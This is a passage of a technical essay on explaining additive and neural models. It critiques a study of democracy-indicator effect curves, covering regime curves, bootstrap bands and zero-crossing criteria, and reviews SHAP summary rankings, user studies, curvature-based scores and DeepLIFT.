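According to the paper, the effects of freedom of expression and judicial constraints are "essentially flat in low regimes" and become strongly positive past a threshold. If "low regimes" means low values of the source, this describes one bent curve, which the additive model can produce. If it means the group with the worst elections, that group's curve is flat while another curve rises, which the model as defined can't produce. The figure's caption refers to "regime-specific sensitivity", which suggests the second meaning.

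The plotted curves could still differ in shape if each covers only the source values common in its group. In the table, countries with poor elections might mostly lie between −1 and 0, where the curve is flat, and countries with good elections between 0 and 2, where it rises. Two pieces of the same curve would then look like two different effects. The shapes could also differ if the plots show conditional averages instead of ICE curves. The formula in the democracy section does look like a conditional average, because it subtracts the overall expected prediction from the expected prediction when the source's latest value is $x$. Such averages also reflect whatever tends to accompany $x$, which can differ between groups. According to the surrounding text, however, the curves come from setting all the lags and holding the other inputs fixed.

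Kuskova and colleagues link to the study's code in the paper, so readers can check directly by evaluating two of the curves at the same source values and subtracting one from the other. If the difference is constant, the regimes differ only in height; otherwise, the calculation departs from the published definition.

Kuskova and colleagues come close to this point when they note, among the limitations, that in models with explicit interactions, the interactions would appear as differences between the regime curves. In their later paper on gates, *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?*, they write more directly that additive neural models "cannot naturally express" effects that depend on another variable. A gated model could test whether freedom of expression matters more where elections are already fairly clean.

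Even in NAVAR, the curves would not have to be parallel if we varied only one lag of the source. If we change only the latest value and leave the seven older ones as they were, the result can depend on those older values, which may differ between countries with good and bad elections. Kuskova and colleagues report that the regime patterns also appear when they vary one lag at a time. Such patterns could be real features of the fitted model, but they would come from the source's own history and not from the level of clean elections.

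### The confidence bands

Kuskova and colleagues resample the country-years 200 times, recompute the curves each time and draw 95% bands around them. The bands are narrow, which the researchers take as confirmation that the thresholds, plateaus and reversals are stable.

For an additive model, however, this result is guaranteed. The procedure as described doesn't retrain the model, so $f_{ij}(x, \ldots, x)$ is the same in all 200 resamples. Only the average contribution $\bar c_r$ changes, which moves the whole curve up or down. A threshold would appear in every resample even if the network had learned it from noise.

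The width of the bands is also easy to predict. Each group has about 1,251 country-years. If the contributions within a group have a standard deviation of 0.1, the 95% band for their average extends about

$$1.96 \times \frac{0.1}{\sqrt{1251}} \approx 0.006$$

in each direction. Kuskova and colleagues call it conservative to resample individual country-years and not whole countries. Usually the opposite is true. Consecutive windows from one country share seven of their eight years, so they carry much less information than the same number of independent windows, and treating them as independent makes the bands too narrow.

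### Zero crossings in 49 of 50 curves

In an appendix, Kuskova and colleagues examine all 50 edges with a score of at least 0.005, not just the four chosen edges. They classify each curve by four criteria, and a curve can meet several of them.

| Label | Criterion | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | Fewer than 10% of the steps along the curve go against its main direction | 43 (86%) |
| Threshold activation | The response in the low group is less than 40% of that in the high group | 5 (10%) |
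| Saturating | One end of the curve covers less than 15% of the range covered by the middle | 16 (32%) |
| Regime reversal | The curve for all groups together crosses zero | 49 (98%) |

Kuskova and colleagues interpret the last row as evidence that the direction of influence reverses between less and more democratic countries in 98% of cases. They make their strongest claim in the conference's summary for general readers, where they write that effects which look uniformly positive in stable democracies "reverse direction in more fragile ones" and warn that interventions based on scores alone could be misguided.

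But the criterion counts zero crossings, not slope reversals. Almost every lag-aggregated curve crosses zero, because it measures the difference from the average contribution, and that average normally lies between the curve's lowest and highest points. One would therefore expect a result close to 100% whatever the shapes of the effects.

The table confirms this. Of the 50 edges, 43 have monotone curves and 49 have curves that cross zero, so at least 43 + 49 − 50 = 42 have curves that do both. For those 42, the direction of the effect is essentially the same throughout. The criterion also uses the curve for all groups together, so it does not compare more and less democratic countries. If the group curves are parallel, they rise and fall at the same source values, which rules out the reversal described in the summary.

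Kuskova and colleagues also report that all 50 edges show at least one sign of nonlinearity, but they count zero crossings as a sign. The other signs are saturation (16 edges), threshold activation (5) and non-monotonicity (7). Between 16 and 28 edges show at least one of these three, depending on how much the groups overlap.

Only the seven non-monotone curves could have a clear slope reversal, but the criterion counts steps in the wrong direction, not how far the curve moves, so small wiggles on a nearly flat stretch could be enough to make a curve count as non-monotone. The saturation criterion depends on how much of the curve counts as an end, which the paper doesn't specify. If each end were a tenth of the grid, a straight line would have a ratio of 10/80 = 12.5% and would qualify as saturating. Since most of the monotone curves don't qualify, the ends are probably longer than a tenth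 of the grid.

If the threshold criterion defines "response" as the distance between a curve's highest and lowest points, parallel curves have the same response, so the ratio is always 100% and no edge can qualify. Five edges do qualify, so either the criterion depends on the height of the curves or the curves aren't parallel over the points used. The criterion doesn't establish in either case that an institution matters only in countries with better elections.

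### Which results hold up

The survey's strongest evidence is for saturation, because it concerns the shape of a single curve and doesn't depend on comparing regimes. About a third of the fitted curves seem to level off, though part of this may come from the measurement scale. V-Dem's indices run from 0 to 1, so a country already close to 1 on clean elections can't improve much, however strong its courts become. Kuskova and colleagues themselves note that such ceiling effects are to be expected.

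The shapes of the four main curves are less certain, since the sources are closely correlated. Freedom of expression and freedom of association have a correlation of 0.92, judicial and legislative constraints 0.86, and no pair of the four is below 0.75. When two series move together, the data mainly determine the sum of their effects, and the model can divide that sum in different ways. In the extreme case of two identical series, a straight line can be written as

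$$x = \min(x, 0) + \max(x, 0)$$

The first term rises and then levels off, and the second is flat and then rises. A model that assigned one term to each series would show a saturating effect for one and a threshold effect for the other, although the two terms add up to a straight line. This resembles what Kuskova and colleagues found for legislative and judicial constraints. Their two series aren't identical, so the data favour some ways of dividing the effect between them over others, but with a correlation of 0.86, many different divisions can fit almost equally well.

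For the democracy data, the paper doesn't report retraining the model with other random seeds or on different sets of countries, which would show whether the plateau still appears for legislative constraints and the threshold for judicial ones. Without these checks, the curves are best treated as descriptions of one fitted model. They still support the paper's main point, because a reader who saw only two scores of about 0.2 would not learn that the model had fitted a threshold in one case and a plateau in the other. They don't support the claim that these effects change direction, or switch on, depending on how democratic a country already is.

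## Using several numbers instead of one

Kuskova and colleagues sorted their 50 democracy curves by numerical criteria instead of reading each one, and one badly chosen criterion counted ordinary zero crossings as reversals. With hundreds or thousands of features, though, an analyst has little choice but to start from numbers. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) argue that reviewing that many plots is too burdensome and that comparing even a few is hard. They tried giving developers several numbers per feature, an option that earlier user research had overlooked.

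### Four rankings of the same contributions

Okeson and colleagues start from the mean absolute SHAP value and add three other summaries:

- The range is a feature's largest contribution minus its smallest.
- The typical range is the 95th percentile of the contributions minus the 5th, which leaves out the most extreme cases.
- The frequency in the top three is the share of cases in which the feature's contribution is one of the three largest in absolute size.

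Their first model uses 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranks eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people have extremely high losses. Capital gain ranks third by mean absolute value, at 0.73, but is in the top three for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week has a lower mean absolute value, 0.43, but is in the top three for 34%. Much of capital gain's high average therefore comes from large contributions for a minority of people. Those contributions could average as much as 0.73/0.20 = 3.65.

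In a second model, which predicts the risk of death, red and white blood cell counts both have a large range. But only the white count ranks highly by typical range, so the red count's large range may come from a few outliers.

The same comparison would reveal the rare gene variant that adds 20 to the prediction for one patient in 100. Its range is 20, but its typical range is 0 because both percentiles fall among the 99 patients without it. An effect limited to one season is harder to detect, because the typical range can be nearly the same as for a year-round effect. It is 3.29 megawatts in city A, where temperature matters all year, and 3.37 in city B, where it matters only in summer. But B's mean absolute value is half of A's, so B's contributions must be concentrated in fewer days.

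The range and typical range also help with some shapes. Here they are for the four effects with equal standard deviations:

| Effect | Standard deviation | Mean absolute value | Range | Typical range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.577 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| Threshold | 0.577 | 0.41 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| Saturating | 0.577 | 0.53 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| V-shaped | 0.577 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.80 |

The line and the V still have the same value for each of these numbers, because none of the numbers uses the feature values. The frequency in the top three also depends on the contributions of other features, but if those are independent of this feature, the frequency is also the same for the line and the V.

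### How developers used the rankings

In the summer of 2020, Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten developers with experience of interpretability tools. All ten used the ranking by mean absolute value somewhere in their work, although some knew that it underrates features with a rare but large influence.

Seven of the developers came back for a second interview of about an hour. Each first saw a notebook with the usual ranking, then one that added the other three. Both notebooks also plotted every feature's contributions against its values.

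With the first notebook, most developers described the model using three to five highly ranked features. With the second, they became less sure of their answers. One said the new rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals on how important each feature is". Five of the seven looked for features whose position changed between rankings, or said they would, to find bugs or unexpected behaviour. One traced capital gain's high average to outliers. Another investigated the top-three ranking and found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which suggests missing or mistyped values.

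The developers had the plots from the start, but the plots alone didn't lead them to question the ranking. The extra numbers seem to be why they looked at particular curves. Their main worry was time, and one said the extra rankings would be easy to skip under the deadlines common in industry.

The study can't show that the developers understood the model better, because it didn't score their answers. Everyone saw the notebooks in the same order, so some of the added doubt could come from seeing the same model a second time. Okeson and colleagues chose this order to see how views changed after people had seen the usual ranking. They note that seven experienced users and two datasets are a narrow basis for general conclusions.

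### User studies with curves

More recent studies include curves, but they don't test whether people recognise a threshold or a plateau. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) explained seven decisions of a loan model to 438 people, most of them not experts. Each person saw one of six formats. The average comprehension score was between 36 and 41 for each of the four formats that show every feature's influence in bars or a table, and 23.9 for the individual applicant's ICE curves.

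The questions suited bars better than curves because they covered the model's decision, the strongest feature and the direction of each feature's effect. Bars show the last two directly, whereas a reader of curves has to work out the strongest feature from how much each curve moves. No question covered where an effect levels off. In a follow-up experiment, making this information explicit in the curve format raised comprehension, which supports printing numbers beside curves.

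In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore a model of survival on the Titanic. The experts preferred partial dependence plots and other dense displays, and some called bar plots too simplistic, while the novices preferred bar plots. The novices answered slightly more of the ten test questions correctly (81% against 74%), but with groups this small the difference could easily be chance. The study recorded which plots people liked but did not measure which plots led them to correct answers.

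In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people an importance ranking, partial dependence curves and SHAP values for single cases. All 20 completed the task with the ranking, and 18 completed the one with the curves. Since everyone used all three methods, the study can't show what a person with only the ranking would have missed. The user study in *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* compares accuracy between formats, but those formats are curves and heatmaps.

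### Scores based on slopes

Another way to add numbers is to measure the model's slopes, which depend on the feature values. Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025), in *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, give every feature four scores. For a model $f$, they average over a sample of cases:

$$\text{Impact}_i = E\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|, \qquad \text{Volatility}_i = \operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

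$$\text{Non-linearity}_i = E\left|\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\right|, \qquad \text{Interaction}_i = \sum_{j \neq i} E\left|\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\right|$$

The first derivative is the slope of the prediction in feature $i$ with all other features fixed. Impact is the average size of this slope, and Volatility measures how much the slope differs between cases. Non-linearity measures how fast the slope changes as feature $i$ changes, and Interaction measures how fast it changes as other features change.

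The Impact score adds little to existing rankings, since its correlation with the mean absolute SHAP value was 0.96 on the California housing data. The other three scores can separate features that SHAP importance ranks close together. In a synthetic loan dataset where risk is high for both young and old applicants, age has a mean absolute SHAP value of 4.5 and a loan-purpose feature has one of 6.2, but their Non-linearity scores are 6.00 and 0.06.

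In their main practical test, Najafi and colleagues generated credit data in which the target depends only on curved effects and interactions. They first trained a small neural network on the data and computed its scores:

| Feature | Non-linearity | Interaction | Impact | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 6.94 | 0.32 | 3.37 | 4.07 |
| Loan purpose risk | 0.66 | 6.90 | 4.21 | 2.45 |
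| Recent credit inquiries | 0.56 | 5.34 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| Employment stability | 0.14 | 2.04 | 1.25 | 0.26 |

Najafi and colleagues then fitted a linear regression to the raw features, which explained 0.9% of the variance. Guided by the scores, they added the square of the debt-to-income ratio and the product of loan purpose risk and recent inquiries, and the same kind of regression then explained 69.7%. So the scores led to useful changes without anyone reading a curve, though the data were built to contain this kind of effect. The researchers didn't test whether an analyst with ordinary plots would have found the same two terms.

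Their labels are less reliable than the numbers. They call loan purpose risk a "hidden interactor", a category they define by high Interaction and low Impact, but it has the highest Impact in the table.

Low scores can also mean that the model has failed to learn. On another synthetic credit dataset, a network that was too small explained 25% of the variance, and its scores didn't reveal the roles built into the data. A larger network explained 99%, and only the intended pair interacted strongly. Even in the larger network, the Interaction scores stayed near zero for the first 60 passes through the training data.

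### The four scores on simple shapes

The table below gives the scores for simple functions, to show which effects cannot be distinguished by their scores. Here $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1, and $z$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of $x$. The second derivative doesn't exist at a sharp corner, so the values in the Non-linearity column are for very slightly rounded corners.

| Effect of $x$ | Impact | Volatility | Non-linearity | Interaction |
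|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $-x$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\lvert x\rvert$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $xz$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $\max(x, 0)$, flat and then rising | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $\min(x, 0)$, rising and then flat | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

Volatility distinguishes $\lvert x\rvert$ from $x$, which the standard deviation of the contributions can't do when the two are scaled alike. But $\lvert x\rvert$ and $xz$ have the same Volatility, because both have a slope of 1 for half the cases and −1 for the other half. The slope of $\lvert x\rvert$ depends on $x$ itself, while that of $xz$ depends on $z$. The Interaction score distinguishes them, but it requires all the second derivatives, whose number grows with the square of the number of features. By default, Najafi and colleagues skip it and compute only the other three scores.

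The rising and falling lines get the same four scores because absolute values and variances don't depend on the sign of the slope. Averaging the slopes without taking absolute values would give 1 for the rising line and −1 for the falling one, which indicates direction, as the correlation and the φ-table's coefficient do.

The last two rows matter more for telling shapes apart, because all four scores are identical even though one effect starts at a threshold and the other saturates. Rotating the graph of $\max(x, 0)$ by 180° gives $\min(x, 0)$, so the two have the same slopes equally often, in the opposite order. The average second derivative with its sign kept would separate them, at 0.5 and −0.5, but no finite list of continuous summaries separates all curves.

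The scale of the inputs also affects the scores. Najafi and colleagues replace each feature value with its rank, on a scale from 0 to 1. They support their diagnosis of the debt-to-income ratio by noting that its Non-linearity is more than double its Impact. On a scale from −1 to 1, slopes would halve and second derivatives would fall to a quarter, so both scores would be about 1.7.

Ranks can even make a straight line look curved. Suppose most values of a feature are small, so that the case at rank $u$ has the value $u^2$. If the effect equals the feature's value, it is a straight line on the original scale, but its slope with respect to rank is $2u$ and its second derivative is 2. Impact is then 1 and Non-linearity is 2.

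### Jumps and rounded corners

A threshold effect with a true jump has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, where the slope is undefined. All four scores are therefore zero, however large the effect. This would happen with any model made of decision trees, which is one reason the method requires a differentiable model, such as a neural network.

A continuous network replaces the jump with a steep ramp, and the width of the ramp then affects the scores. Take the two-sided threshold effect from before, with jumps of 0.816 at −0.5 and 0.5, and replace each jump with a straight ramp of width $w$. Impact is 0.82 for any narrow ramp, but Volatility is

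$$\tfrac{2}{3}\left(\tfrac{1}{w} - 1\right)$$

which is 6 for $w = 0.1$ and 66 for $w = 0.01$, although the two curves look almost the same. At the smaller width, only about 1% of cases lie on a ramp. A sample of 1,000 cases would then base both scores on about ten of them.

Many networks consist of ReLU units, which compute $\max(0, x)$. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. To get usable second derivatives, Najafi and colleagues temporarily replace each ReLU with a Softplus function, $\log(1 + e^{\beta x})/\beta$, which rounds the corner less as $\beta$ increases.

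As a result, two networks that compute exactly the same function can get different scores. One network could compute $\lvert x\rvert$ as $\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$. Another could multiply $x$ by 10 first and divide the result by 10. With $\beta = 1$, the smoothed slopes are $\tanh(x/2)$ and $\tanh(5x)$:

| Network for $\lvert x\rvert$ | Impact | Volatility | Non-linearity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without rescaling | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
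| With rescaling | 0.86 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

An analyst can check for this by computing the scores with several values of $\beta$. If a feature's scores change a lot, they partly reflect the smoothing.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a problem with using slopes to explain single predictions. In its example, a network's output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays level. When both inputs are 1, both slopes are zero, and setting just one of them to 0 leaves the output unchanged. Either test would suggest that neither input matters, although together they produce the whole output.

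Their method, DeepLIFT, instead compares the case with a chosen reference. With both inputs at 0 as the reference, the output differs by 1, and DeepLIFT assigns half of that to each input. It also avoids sudden jumps at thresholds. For a unit that stays at 0 until its input passes 10, multiplying the slope by the input gives 0 just below 10 and slightly more than 10 just above it. With a reference input of 0, DeepLIFT's value grows smoothly from 0 as the input passes 10.

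Contributions measured from an average have the same advantage. Suppose a blood-pressure drug has a threshold of 20 mg, and half of a group takes none while the other half takes 40 mg. The slope is zero for every patient, but the dose contributions are −5 and 5 mmHg. But if everyone takes 40 mg, the contributions are also zero, and only a reference outside the group, such as no drug, would reveal the effect.

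### Numbers to screen features, then curves

One workable approach is to use the numbers to choose which curves to draw. For every feature, the report would give the standard deviation or mean absolute value, the range and typical range, and the correlation between feature value and contribution, plus slope-based scores if the model allows them. It would then show curves for features with large effects and for those whose numbers are inconsistent with each other.

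The kind of disagreement suggests what to plot:

| Pattern | Possible causes | Plot |
|---|---|---|
| Range much larger than typical range | A rare strong effect, an outlier or a data error | Contributions of individual cases against the feature |
| Large standard deviation, correlation near 0 | A turn in the curve, or an effect that depends on another feature | ICE curves |
| High Non-linearity, low Interaction | A threshold, a plateau or a turn | Partial dependence or ICE curves |
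| High Interaction | An effect that depends on another feature | Separate curves for different values of the other feature |

The second row should be read with care because a nonzero correlation doesn't rule out a turn, as the sign-changing effect with a correlation of 0.90 showed. Features with large effects should therefore be plotted as curves even when their numbers agree.

The choice of plot also matters. The SHAP dependence plot in Günther and colleagues' explanation cards has a dotted envelope. If the envelope is too wide, the plot doesn't reflect how the prediction behaves, and readers shouldn't use it to judge what changing the feature would do.

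CALM, the additive model with several curves per feature, already screens in this way. It searches for separate regions only for features whose ICE curves differ in shape at least as much as those of the median feature, and gives the others a single curve. This shortens the search, but the spread of the curves is averaged over cases, so a feature with an interaction that is strong for only a few cases can fall below the cut-off.

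Screening features one at a time can discard a group of correlated features that matter together. If ten nearly identical features each contribute $0.1x$, where $x$ is standard normal, each has a mean absolute value of 0.08, but their sum has a mean absolute value of 0.80. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models* (2025) proposes scoring a group by the mean absolute value of its members' summed contributions, which requires no retraining. Screening groups before single features would keep these ten if the analyst knows which features belong together.

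The more serious risk is that screening removes a strong local effect. A list of the 20 largest mean absolute values could easily leave out the gene variant, whose average is only 0.40 although it decides one patient's prediction. Adding every feature with a large range would keep the variant, but would also keep features whose range is large only because of one faulty measurement. Computing the numbers separately for known groups helps with an effect like city B's, but only if someone thinks to separate the seasons.

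Even a formal guarantee doesn't remove this risk. The theorem of Bhattacharjee and colleagues bounds the mean squared error from dropping a feature with a small average SHAP value, but the error for an individual can still be large. Suppose a feature raises the predicted probability of a disease from 0.1 to 0.9 for one patient in 1,000 and has no effect on the others. A model that ignores the feature and predicts 0.1 for that patient has a mean squared error of only $0.8^2/1000 = 0.00064$ relative to the original, yet that patient would be told that the disease is unlikely.
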